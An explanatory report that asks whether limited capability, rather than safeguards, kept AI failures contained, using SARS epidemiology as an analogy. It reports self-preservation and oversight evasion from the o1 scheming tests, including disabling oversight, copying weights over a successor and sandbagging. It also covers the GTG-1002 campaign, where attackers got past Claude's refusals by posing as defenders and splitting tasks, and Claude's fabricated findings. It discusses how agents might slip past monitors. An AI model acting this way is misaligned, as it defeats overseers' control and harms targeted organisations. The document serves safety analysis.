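# Limited capability as the reason AI failures stayed contained

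## What does it mean to say that inability kept an AI failure contained?

AI systems sometimes deceive their users, go beyond their instructions or break their developers' rules. Few of these failures are known to have caused serious harm. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (September 2026) relayed an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios's unnamed sources said that most of the results are not public and that most have no known link to tangible harm.

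The failures may have ended harmlessly because the models were not capable enough to do more harm. This explanation has a precedent in epidemiology, since health authorities could stop the respiratory disease SARS in 2003 partly because of how the virus spread.

If inability is the right explanation, a harmless outcome is poor evidence that any other safeguard worked. Suppose an AI system tries to break into a database, gets the commands wrong and stops. The outcome would have been the same whether the monitoring was excellent or useless. A developer who credits the monitoring is mistaken, and the same monitoring may fail to stop a more capable model.

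### The basic terms

An AI model is a trained program, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that produces text or other output in response to input. An AI agent is a model plus software that lets it act. Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event defined an agent as a model that makes decisions and software that interacts with external systems. In practice that software runs commands, edits files, opens web pages and sends messages.

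Capability is what a model can do when it tries, given suitable tools and enough attempts. Access is the set of tools, permissions, credentials and network connections that a model has in a particular job. The two are easy to confuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an agent that deleted a software company's entire codebase in July 2025. Deleting files requires permission but almost no capability.

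Autonomy is how long and how freely an agent acts without a person reviewing its steps. Chris Painter is president of METR, a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of leading AI models. He told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that agents often do so much, so quickly, that people can't supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies then rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

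Researchers often express capability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The model itself may finish much faster. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported in February that coding agents could reliably complete some tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. In September, Painter said that agents can complete tasks that take experts days. That is a looser standard than reliable completion, so the two figures don't give a growth rate.

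A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent, detect or stop harm. It may belong to the developer, like a monitor that reads an agent's actions, or to a third party, like the security system of a company whose server the agent tries to enter. A model shows restraint when it does not attempt the harmful action, or stops on its own, although it could go on.

### Three conditions for harm

An agent does serious harm only if it attempts a harmful action, is able to carry it out, and isn't stopped in time. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, uses two conditions instead of three. The model must attempt the action, and the action must succeed despite Anthropic's mitigations. A less capable model and a better safeguard both lower the chance of success, so a reader who sees only that the chance is low can't tell which is responsible. METR's *Frontier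 Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sorts its evidence into means, motive and opportunity, which is closer to the three conditions used here.

Written as probabilities, for one agent in one setting:

$$P(H) = P(A)\times P(C \mid A)\times P(N \mid A, C)$$

Here $H$ is serious harm and $A$ is an attempt. $C$ means that the agent could complete the action if nobody interfered, and $N$ means that no safeguard stops it. The vertical bar means "given", so $P(N \mid A, C)$ is the chance that the safeguards fail to stop an attempt that would otherwise have worked.

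In a hypothetical case, an agent attempts something seriously harmful in 1 job out of 100. It can complete 1 in 50 of those attempts, and the safeguards miss 1 in 10 of the attempts it can complete, so harm follows in 1 job out of 50,000. If the agent could complete 4 in 5 attempts, but attempted harm at the same rate and faced the same safeguards, harm would follow in 1 job out of 1,250, which is forty times as often.

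In reality something else probably would change. An agent that is better at breaking into servers is likely to be better at getting past the monitoring too, so $P(N \mid A, C)$ tends to rise with $P(C \mid A)$. The useful quantity is therefore the inability margin, the gap between what a model can do and what it would need to do to cause serious harm despite the safeguards in place. The margin can change because the model's capabilities change or because the safeguards do. Google DeepMind's argument that its models could not do severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend) illustrates this. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), DeepMind reasons that oversight of employees has historically stopped all but the most skilled human saboteurs, so a model under comparable oversight would need the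 stealth of a top human. The reviewers found no case studies or empirical evidence behind that premise. But the argument correctly ties the capability a model would need to the strength of the oversight, so weaker oversight would shrink the margin even if the model stayed the same.

"Serious" also needs a threshold. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) focuses on catastrophes, such as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Anthropic also counts actions, such as tampering with the results of safety research, that do no visible damage now but raise the risk of major harm from later models. An incident can therefore be serious by Anthropic's standard but not by the paper's.

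### Four explanations for a harmless ending

Restraint keeps $P(A)$ low or ends an attempt partway, inability keeps $P(C \mid A)$ low, and safeguards keep $P(N \mid A, C)$ low. The remaining explanation is that the setting contained little to damage, or gave the agent no way to reach it. Both conditions also keep $P(C \mid A)$ low, but for reasons unrelated to the model's skill. *SysAdmin* (2026) recounts an experiment in which researchers told agents to win against a chess engine, and agents that were losing manipulated the game to force a win. The manipulation worked, and nobody was harmed because only a chess game was at stake.

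Classifying lack of access requires a convention, because developers often withhold access on purpose. Cutting an agent off from the internet to prevent harm is a safeguard. If the agent had no connection because its job didn't require one, the lack of harm was a by-product of the setting, and that protection lasts only until someone gives the agent a job that requires one.

Much of this sorting has counterparts in the literature on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Clymer and colleagues distinguish inability arguments (the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers), control arguments (it could not do so given the measures in place) and trustworthiness arguments (it could, but it behaves as intended). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk,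 Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stix and colleagues made a broader distinction in 2025 between intrinsic factors (capability and propensity) and extrinsic factors (permissions, deployment context and affordances, which are the actions open to a system).

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) groups inability and restraint together as examples of an "intrinsic argument." The example of inability is a system that is incapable of serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it, and the example of restraint is a system trained to refuse forbidden requests. A user who finds the right wording may quickly get past a refusal, but rewording a request can't give a model a skill it lacks.

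### Two counterfactual tests

The outcome alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. We can mostly distinguish them by asking whether the same model would have done harm without the safeguards, and whether a more capable model would have done harm with the same safeguards in place.

In an invented case, a company sets an agent to reorganise its files overnight, and the agent tries to copy a folder of customer records to an outside server, which nobody asked it to do. In the morning the server is empty. Whether inability kept the failure contained depends on why the copy failed. The table varies that cause and adds a third column, which is explained later. The firewall in the table is a filter on network traffic, and the more capable model is just as inclined as the original to attempt the copy.

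| Why the copy failed | Same model, no safeguards | More capable model, same safeguards | More capable model, no safeguards | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets the upload command wrong and gives up; no safeguard covers outgoing traffic | No harm | Harm | Harm | Inability |
| The command is right; a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic | Harm | No harm | Harm | Safeguard |
| The command is right; the firewall blocks only certain addresses, and the agent finds no way round | Harm | Harm | Harm | Safeguard and inability, both needed |
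| The agent breaks off unprompted and reports that the records are confidential | No harm | No harm | No harm | Restraint |
| The folder holds dummy records | No harm | No harm | No harm | Low stakes |
| The command is wrong, and a firewall blocks all outgoing traffic | No harm | No harm | Harm | Inability and safeguard, each sufficient |

The partial firewall is the misleading case, because the company can truthfully report that its firewall stopped the copy, yet the next model may send the files through an address that the firewall permits.

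In the case of the wrong command behind a complete firewall, either obstacle alone would have kept the records in. Testing one factor at a time therefore suggests that neither made a difference, because the copy still fails if the firewall is removed or if a better model is used. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it is a problem for any account that defines a cause as something without which the outcome would have changed. Clymer and colleagues use a definition of that kind for harm: an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe occurs and would have been unlikely without the system's direct involvement. For containment, the remedy is to change both factors at once, as the third column does. Harm then occurs in this case, but still not in the cases of restraint and dummy records.

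The malformed command failed before it reached the firewall, so the model's inability stopped this attempt, and a history of the incident should say so. The firewall was only a backup here, but someone deciding whether to install a stronger model should care almost entirely about whether it works, and the incident didn't test that.

Safeguards can back each other up in the same way. AI Central's *Profitable Panic*, a commentary that treats the year's incidents as overblown, recounts how an Anthropic model in automated testing submitted a fabricated tip to a Philadelphia website about unsolved murders. The site's spam filter caught the tip, and police procedure requires a person to review any tip before it reaches an investigator. Without the filter, the reviewer might well have caught it. Inability did not contain this failure, because the model had already submitted the tip. Both safeguards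 belonged to third parties, so the episode is not evidence that Anthropic's own safeguards worked.

Real incident reports often leave out the information that the two tests require. In *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026), the senators mention a case much like the invented one. The AI firm Cohere reported that Qwen, a model from a Chinese developer, tried to connect to a Chinese server without permission during testing. A bad command, a missing permission or a firewall could each have ended such an attempt, and neither of the two tests can be applied until someone knows which one did.

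An investigator with the right access could run the tests instead of guessing. METR has documented 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour and wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. With the model and a copy of its environment, an investigator could switch off one safeguard at a time, then substitute a newer model, and repeat each run enough times to estimate how often each outcome occurs. The results would still be hard to interpret, because a newer model differs from the old one in inclination as well as skill. Some models can also tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues note, so the misbehaviour may not recur in the copy.

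### Why the cause matters for forecasting

AI Central complains that the media cover AI incidents the way they cover plane crashes, while systems that work normally go unreported. This is a fair point about how often agents attempt harmful things, but a weaker reason for calm about the future. Last year's crash record is a good guide to next year's because the aircraft will be nearly the same, whereas developers deliberately replace their models with more capable ones several times a year. Inability therefore becomes less effective at containing failures even if nobody makes a mistake, and safeguards keep up with new models only if someone works on them.

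In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It judged that they posed no significant safety risk "for a model at this capability level" but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) sets out a safety case against scheming that rests partly on inability, and anticipates that any future version will drop that part. In 2024, Clymer and colleagues predicted that developers would rely mostly on inability at first, then on control, then on trustworthiness.

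How fast the margin is closing is less certain. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's November 2026 estimate, from an investigation of Anthropic, that capabilities are advancing roughly twice as fast (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times) as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, and nobody can monitor the margin without measuring them. Risk can be low today even if the margin has nearly gone. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk, but also called it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

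To be useful to a forecaster, the second test needs an estimate of how much stronger the model would have to be to cause harm, and of how many months away such a model is. Answering only "yes, a stronger model would have done harm" is close to trivial, because some sufficiently capable model would presumably get past almost any safeguard.

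## Why could SARS be contained in 2003, and how far does the comparison carry?

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) is a lung disease caused by a coronavirus. The first probable patient fell ill in China in November 2002, and the last large outbreaks ended in June 2003. WHO's *Summary of probable SARS cases* (2015) lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths, so almost one patient in ten died. About a fifth of patients were healthcare workers.

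Doctors had no vaccine or effective drug for SARS. Health authorities relied on isolation, which separates people who are ill, and quarantine, which restricts people who have been exposed to a patient but aren't ill yet. They also tightened infection control in hospitals. These old measures don't stop every disease, but they worked against SARS partly because of when patients became infectious.

### Illness came before infectiousness

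People with SARS usually felt ill well before they were most infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, cite measurements in which the amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after the first symptoms. They knew of no confirmed case of someone without symptoms passing on the virus. Doctors therefore had several days to isolate a patient who was recognisably ill but not yet very infectious.

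Fraser and colleagues built a general test on this observation, using two quantities. The basic reproduction number, $R_0$, is the average number of people one infected person infects in a population without immunity. If it is above 1, each generation of cases is larger than the last. The second quantity, $\theta$ (theta), is the share of those infections passed on by people who don't yet have symptoms or never develop any.

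Consider a person who would infect $R_0$ others. Of these infections, $\theta R_0$ happen before there are any symptoms to act on, and isolating the sick can't prevent them. The remaining $(1-\theta)R_0$ would happen later. If isolation prevents a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the later infections, then $(1-\varepsilon)(1-\theta)R_0$ of them still occur. Adding the early infections to the late ones that isolation misses gives the reproduction number under isolation:

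$$R_I = \theta R_0 + (1-\varepsilon)(1-\theta)R_0 = R_0\,\bigl(1-\varepsilon(1-\theta)\bigr)$$

The outbreak dies out if $R_I$ is below 1. With perfect isolation ($\varepsilon = 1$), only infections that occur before symptoms remain, so $R_I = \theta R_0$ and isolation works only if $\theta$ is below $1/R_0$. For example, if on average each person infects three others, more than one of them before falling ill, the outbreak grows even if every patient goes into isolation at the first symptom.

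For SARS, Fraser and colleagues estimated an $R_0$ of 2 to 4 from the Hong Kong outbreak and a $\theta$ below 11%. They got the 11% by choosing the assumptions that would make $\theta$ largest, and gave no minimum because nobody had documented any early transmission. They estimated a $\theta$ of 30 to 50% for pandemic influenza and more than 80% for HIV.

Suppose that $R_0$ is 3 and isolation prevents 90% of the later infections. With the SARS ceiling of $\theta = 0.11$,

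$$R_I = 3\times(1-0.9\times0.89)\approx 0.6$$

so 100 cases lead to about 60 new ones, then 36, and only about 8 in the fifth generation. With $\theta = 0.45$, which is within the influenza range,

$$R_I = 3\times(1-0.9\times0.55)\approx 1.5$$

and the fifth generation has about 800 cases. The hospitals are equally good in both calculations, and $R_0$ is the same. (Influenza's real $R_0$ may well not be 3. Keeping it at 3 isolates the effect of timing.)

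Containment still depended on the authorities isolating patients effectively. If isolation prevents only 75% of later infections, the effective reproduction number for SARS is $3\times(1-0.75\times0.89)$, or almost exactly 1, and the outbreak neither grows nor shrinks. With an $R_0$ of 4, isolation would have to prevent about 84% of later infections to keep the outbreak from growing.

All of these numbers are averages for a population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In the real epidemic, a few "superspreading" events caused a large proportion of SARS cases, so containment depended heavily on how early doctors isolated the patients responsible.

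### MERS, SARS and SARS-CoV-2

Comparing SARS with two other coronaviruses helps show what the control measures contributed, because one usually dies out with little intervention and the other escaped containment.

Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) passes repeatedly from animals to people but spreads poorly between people. *Middle East Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus Transmission* gives an overall $R_0$ of 0.45 for Saudi Arabia. At that rate, a chain of infection that starts with one patient reaches fewer than two people on average, including the first, so the virus's limited spread between people is enough to contain it without further measures.

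Even MERS is a less clear example than that figure suggests. Estimates for the outbreak in South Korea range from 8.1, in the same work, to about 1 within hospitals, in *Transmission characteristics of MERS and SARS in the healthcare setting*. A few early superspreading events there infected a disproportionate number of people, and transmission fell sharply once hospitals searched actively for cases. The low figures also come from places that were already taking precautions. *Emergence of MERS-CoV in the Middle East* reports that Cauchemez and colleagues estimated an $R_0$ of 0.63 but warned that it could be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.3 without infection control, and the virus could sustain its own spread if the number were above 1.

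Crowding and slow diagnosis can let MERS spread locally despite the virus's natural limits. *Operational zoonotic containment of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in Saudi Arabia* lists a hospital-linked outbreak of 255 cases in Jeddah in 2014, and associates such outbreaks with overcrowded emergency departments and late recognition of the first patients.

Containing SARS took both the favourable timing of its infectiousness and the public health response. Without the response, SARS would have kept spreading, because its $R_0$ was about 3. It would also have kept spreading if its infectiousness had been timed like influenza's, even with 90% effective isolation. Under the two counterfactual tests for AI incidents, SARS corresponds to the partial firewall, which protected the customer records only because the agent couldn't find a way round it.

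SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, got past the same kind of measures even though each patient infected no more people than with SARS. In *Quantifying SARS-CoV-2 transmission suggests epidemic control with digital contact tracing*, Ferretti, Wymant and colleagues (2020) estimated an $R_0$ of 2.0 from early data in China, which is at the bottom of the range for SARS. The paper, which Fraser co-wrote, reuses his framework. The team studied 40 pairs of patients in which one had very probably infected the other and the dates of both people's symptoms were known. They estimated that 37% of these transmissions occurred before the first person felt ill. A broader model, which also included transmission from contaminated surroundings and from people who never fall ill, gave a $\theta$ of 0.62 (uncertainty range 0.50 to 0.92).

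With those central estimates, even perfect isolation leaves a reproduction number of $2.0 \times 0.62 = 1.24$. At the bottom of the uncertainty range for $\theta$, this number would only just fall to 1. The table applies the formula to all three viruses.

| Virus | $R_0$ | $\theta$ | $R_I$ with 90% effective isolation | $R_I$ with perfect isolation | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MERS, Saudi Arabia | 0.45 | any value | 0.45 or less | 0.45 or less | Dies out without isolation |
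| SARS | 3 | 0.11 (ceiling) | 0.60 | 0.33 | Isolation is needed and is enough |
| SARS-CoV-2, early 2020 | 2.0 | 0.62 | 1.32 | 1.24 | Isolation alone fails |

How much SARS-CoV-2 spreads before symptoms remains uncertain. *Role of presymptomatic transmission of COVID-19* (Zhang, Muscatello and colleagues, 2020) traced contacts in Beijing and found that at least 15 of 100 secondary cases had caught the virus from someone who wasn't yet ill. This is a minimum, and if $\theta$ were really as low as 15%, isolating the sick could have been enough. *Occurrence and transmission potential of asymptomatic and presymptomatic SARS-CoV-2 infections* (Buitrago-Garcia, Ipekci and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 13 modelling studies and concluded that people who later fell ill caused more of the transmission than people who never did. The studies differed too much to combine into one figure.

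Tracing contacts by hand was too slow, so Ferretti and colleagues hoped to use a phone app that would warn a patient's contacts immediately. According to *Combatting SARS-CoV-2 With Digital Contact Tracing and Notification*, whose authors include people who worked on such systems, the apps had a limited impact. A better safeguard had been proposed, but it was not available in time and at the scale the epidemic required.

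A virus can also lose the traits that make it manageable. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities That Affect the Size of Self-Limited Outbreaks* mentions the concern that MERS could adapt and spread as SARS did in 2003. Strains of avian influenza that aren't fully adapted to people raise a similar worry. If such a virus adapts, past containment is weak evidence that the next outbreak can be contained, even if hospitals perform as well as before.

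### Explaining the success afterwards

Fraser and colleagues argued that SARS was controllable because the authorities introduced simple measures effectively and because the virus was only moderately transmissible and not very infectious before symptoms. In *Epidemiology, transmission dynamics and control of SARS*, Anderson, Fraser and colleagues (2004) wrote that "we were lucky this time round" and might not be with the next new disease. The luck was that the virus had these traits. Anderson and colleagues weren't claiming that the epidemic would have ended on its own, since they also judged isolation and quarantine to have been very effective.

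Seven years later, Glasser, Hupert and colleagues (2011), from US health agencies and Weill Cornell Medical College, disputed part of that explanation in *Modeling and public health emergency responses*. They accepted that the timing of infectiousness mattered, but argued that modellers had given too much credit to quarantine and too little to the prompt isolation of people who were already ill. They wrote that modellers, themselves included, may have contributed to "a lingering misunderstanding" of how the epidemic ended.

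Modellers had explored what would happen if the authorities could find most infected contacts before symptoms began. In practice, the authorities found about 5%: 11 of 238 probable cases in Singapore and 24 of 480 in Taiwan. Even if nobody in quarantine infects anyone, a measure that reaches 5% of infected people reduces the reproduction number by only 5%, so it can control a disease only if $R_0$ is below about 1.05. Taiwan quarantined 55,632 contacts to find those 24 cases, and a further 95,828 travellers without finding any.

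Glasser and colleagues argue that SARS ended mainly because patients sought care sooner, doctors diagnosed them sooner and hospitals isolated them more effectively. In Singapore and Taiwan, the share of patients diagnosed within four days of their first symptoms rose from about 20% to about 80% during the outbreak. From measurements of virus in throat samples, the researchers calculated that perfect isolation could have controlled a disease with an $R_0$ of 3 if it began, on average, within 5.2 days of the first symptoms. Isolation that was 80% effective would have had to begin within 4.4 days. They present these calculations as rough, and note that isolation would have to begin even sooner if patients had fewer contacts as they got sicker.

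*Ethics of digital contact tracing and COVID-19* still gives the older explanation, that contact tracing controlled the 2003 outbreak in China because most transmission followed the onset of symptoms. Glasser and colleagues can't rule this out for Beijing, where they had no count of quarantined cases, but their figures for Singapore and Taiwan are evidence against it as a general explanation. The timing of transmission did make SARS containable, but contact tracing was probably not the measure that contained it.

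MERS is another example of how hard it is to tell whether a policy contained a disease. Its transmission between people seemed to decline in the second half of 2013, after health authorities had introduced infection-control policies. *Detecting Differential Transmissibilities* re-examined the evidence and found that the apparent decline could have been due to chance. When there are few outbreaks, several small ones in a row can make a policy look effective even if it isn't.

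The same disputes can arise in AI safety. When a failure ends harmlessly with several safeguards running, a developer may naturally credit the most visible or expensive one. For SARS, at least, counts were available of how many probable cases in Singapore and Taiwan had been in quarantine. Without them, the claim that quarantine had stopped the disease would have been hard to refute.

### θ for an AI agent

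By analogy, $\theta$ for an AI agent is the share of the harm that it does before anyone notices. Suppose that the agent that tried to copy customer records overnight gets the command right and meets no firewall. It would copy 10,000 records at a steady rate over eight hours, and an alarm goes off after one hour. One eighth of the harm comes before the alarm, so $\theta$ is 0.125. If the response prevents 90% of the remaining copying, the company loses about 2,100 records:

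$$10{,}000\times(1-0.9\times0.875)=2{,}125$$

An agent that needed only 45 minutes would finish copying before the alarm went off after an hour. $\theta$ would then be 1, and the response would save nothing, even though the monitoring was no worse than before. An agent could also keep its original pace but disguise the transfers so that the alarm comes hours later. This takes covert capability, the ability to act against oversight without leaving signs that overseers would notice. Both speed and stealth raise $\theta$, and more capable agents tend to have more of both.

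However, low capability doesn't guarantee a low $\theta$. An agent with permission to delete files needs little skill to do so, and can finish before anyone reads the log. Protection then has to come from withholding the permission or keeping backups that make the harm reversible. Epidemiology offers little guidance on backups, because patients can't be restored from a copy.

The formula for reducing harm carries over to AI more easily than the threshold does. An outbreak has a natural threshold at $R_I = 1$ because infected people infect others. A theft of records doesn't itself cause more thefts, so there is no comparable point at which the loss becomes self-sustaining, and someone has to decide how much loss is tolerable. For most of the failures on record, a reproduction number is only a metaphor, but it would apply literally to agents that start further agents, or that take over computers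 and use them to take over more.

SARS is a precedent only for cases in which a model's limitations made imperfect safeguards sufficient. MERS in Saudi Arabia is a better parallel for the claim that models were too weak to do serious harm even without safeguards, though its low $R_0$ there partly reflected hospital precautions. A developer whose situation resembles SARS can't use the model's weakness to justify relaxing its safeguards, and needs to strengthen them when the model gets stronger.

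### Where the comparison breaks down

Even for SARS, the virus's trait is hard to separate from the response to it. Fraser and colleagues point out that if doctors take time to isolate people who are already ill, the infections during that delay also belong in $\theta$, since isolation comes too late to prevent them. In Hong Kong, delays shortened after the start of the outbreak, but delays of two days or more persisted throughout. With an $R_0$ of 3 and 90% effective isolation, the outbreak stays under control only while $\theta$ is below about 0.26, so slow hospitals could have lost control of a virus that faster ones would have stopped. For smallpox, $\theta$ also depends on whether doctors act on the early fever or wait for the rash.

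Epidemiologists can at least partly separate the traits of a virus from the quality of the response to it. A patient's fever begins regardless of what the hospital does next, and laboratories can measure how much virus is present before and after it begins. An AI agent has no equivalent of a fever. Whether its behaviour produces a visible sign depends on which actions the developer logs, who or what reads the logs, and how soon. If people notice most AI failures early, the models may be clumsy or the monitoring may be good, and we need the two counterfactual tests to tell which, because the timing alone is not enough.

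Missing cases are also a bigger problem for AI. Fraser and colleagues recommend estimating $\theta$ by tracing contacts among the first few hundred patients, which works well if nearly everyone infected eventually becomes ill, as happened with SARS. But an agent's harmful action may never come to light. Such actions have the highest possible $\theta$, and an estimate based only on known incidents omits them, so it will make AI failures look easier to catch than they are.

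Anderson and colleagues' remark about luck fits viruses better than AI models. The next new virus may be easier or harder to contain than the last. MERS, which appeared after SARS, spread less easily between people, while SARS-CoV-2 was much harder to stop. Developers, by contrast, try to make each model more capable than its predecessor, and the skills they want for ordinary work, such as writing software and completing long tasks without help, are also useful for causing harm. The next model can therefore be expected to be harder to contain, even without bad luck. But developers can examine a new model before anyone outside is exposed to it and decide not to release it, which no health authority could do with a new virus in 2002.

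The most serious difference is that an AI agent may be able to recognise containment measures and work around them. SARS patients generally had good reasons to cooperate, since they felt ill and wanted treatment. Public campaigns brought them to hospital sooner, which made isolation more effective as the epidemic went on, and the virus could not delay symptoms in response. Within a single task, an AI agent may be able to read the rules of its environment, notice that a monitor is running and choose a route that the monitor doesn't cover. Even an agent that isn't hostile and is only trying to finish a job may treat a blocked connection as an obstacle and look for another one.

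Fraser's formula treats $\varepsilon$ and $\theta$ as fixed numbers that researchers can estimate early in an outbreak and use for the rest of it. If an agent adapts, both depend on what it knows about the safeguards. A monitor that catches 90% of one model's harmful actions may catch far fewer of the next model's.

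## What stopped AI misbehaviour from doing serious harm up to early 2026?

The evidence comes from tests of OpenAI's model o1 in late 2024, a hacking campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025, a collection of incidents that users posted online, and METR's inspection of four AI developers in early 2026. Nobody reran these events with the safeguards switched off or with a stronger model, so the two counterfactual tests can give only estimates. These estimates suggest that limited capability prevented serious harm less often than one might expect.

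### The o1 tests

OpenAI's (2024) system card for o1 describes the model's safety tests, including some by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for scheming in AI systems. Apollo gave the model a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and set it to work alone at a command line. Partway through, the model found clear evidence that its developer or user wanted something else. It could adopt the intended goal, openly pursue the goal Apollo had set, or pursue that goal covertly, and only covert pursuit counted as scheming.

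o1 tried to switch off what appeared to be its oversight in 5% of runs. It tried to copy out its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and overwrite its successor in 2%, and secretly altered data to favour its own goal in 19%. When Apollo gave it a goal without the strong instruction, the rates fell to under 1%, zero and 6% respectively. OpenAI's older GPT-4o did none of this in the same tests.

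Apollo thought such behaviour was unlikely to lead to catastrophe, because o1 didn't appear capable enough as an agent. OpenAI reported this as a subjective judgement and added that Apollo hadn't designed the tests to assess that risk directly. According to TIME's *New Tests Reveal AI Capacity for Deception*, Apollo's director, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that Apollo wasn't claiming the scenarios were realistic or could end in catastrophe "under current capabilities".

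The tests themselves ended harmlessly because little was at stake. TIME describes one in which Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus read that its fictional employer planned to replace it, and copied a file that appeared to contain its own weights over the new model. The file didn't contain the real weights, because Apollo had no access to them. Removing every safeguard or using a far more capable model would have made no difference, so by the two counterfactual tests this is a case of low stakes.

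Inability matters only to the question of what o1 would have done with real weights and somewhere to send them. The system card has some indirect evidence on this. In METR's tests, an earlier version of o1 did about as well as people who had two hours for each task. But around 70% of its failures looked spurious, for example because it misused its tools, so METR didn't treat the result as an upper limit. OpenAI found that o1 solved 13% of professional-level hacking challenges when it had 12 attempts at each. Apollo's judgement was therefore plausible, but it rested on tests of other things and on imperfect attempts to bring out the model's best performance.

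Apollo's results give another reason to be careful with low scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 99% on a simple maths test when it was trying to do well, but 34% after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove its mathematical abilities. Performing below one's ability on a test is called sandbagging, and it can make a model look safer than it is.

A month later, the law professor Peter Salib argued in *Rogue AI Moves Three Steps Closer* (Salib, 2025) that the main reason not to worry about losing control of existing models was that "they cannot yet outsmart us". He thought this protection was unlikely to last, given the scores of OpenAI's newly unveiled o3 in advanced mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles. But he also thought o3 was so expensive to run that, at least for a while, a runaway copy would have few data centres to go to.

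Scheming continued in later models. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* reports covert actions by o3, o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But more than a year after Salib wrote, METR still found that agents were poor at the kind of judgement a lasting escape would require. Scores in mathematics and programming contests predicted that ability poorly.

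### False results in a spying campaign

In September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers who were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

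The hackers supplied the harmful intent in this case, so it was misuse rather than Claude disobeying its users. Restraint could have helped only if Claude had refused the work, as Anthropic had trained it to do. Claude didn't refuse, because the hackers claimed to be security staff running defensive tests and split the attack into tasks that each looked routine.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as the move from reconnaissance to attack and the choice of which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes.

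Claude's unreliability hindered the GTG-1002 hackers. It often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, claiming to have credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check all its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The obstacle was smaller for GTG-1002 because it had people to do the checking. An agent working alone with the same flaw would have had nobody to correct it, so a model's unreliability protects less against skilled human misuse than against the model acting by itself.

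Anthropic also limited the harm by eventually detecting the hackers' sustained activity. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By then the hackers had stolen data from some of their targets. Evidence also suggests that they gave other teams lasting access, which banning Claude accounts wouldn't undo.

There would probably have been more harm under both counterfactual tests. Without the bans, the same model would presumably have managed more intrusions, since it had already managed several. A more reliable model would have wasted less of the hackers' time and got further before the bans. It is unknown how much each factor contributed, as Anthropic doesn't say how many of the remaining targets escaped because Claude failed, because their own security held, or because the bans came in time. Anthropic also gives no start date for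 the campaign, so nobody outside the company can calculate $\theta$, the share of the harm that came before detection.

### Incidents that users noticed

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), who work with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, searched posts on X for AI misbehaviour that people had encountered in ordinary use. They collected about 3.4 million posts from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chat.

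A language model discarded posts that were clearly irrelevant, which left 183,420. A second model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the remaining posts and their transcripts and scored each post from 0 to 9 for how strongly it showed real scheming or related behaviour, such as openly ignoring an instruction. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5, then merged those that described the same event, which left 698 incidents.

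The scoring seems reasonably reliable. Two human experts also scored 52 posts, and the model's agreement with their consensus was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70, although the consensus of two people is easier to match than either person alone. Still, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, which means the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or there was some doubt about credibility.

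| Posts on X | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioning AI with a negative reaction | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3 times |
| Passing the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7 times |
| Distinct incidents scoring 5 or more | 65 | 319 | 4.9 times |

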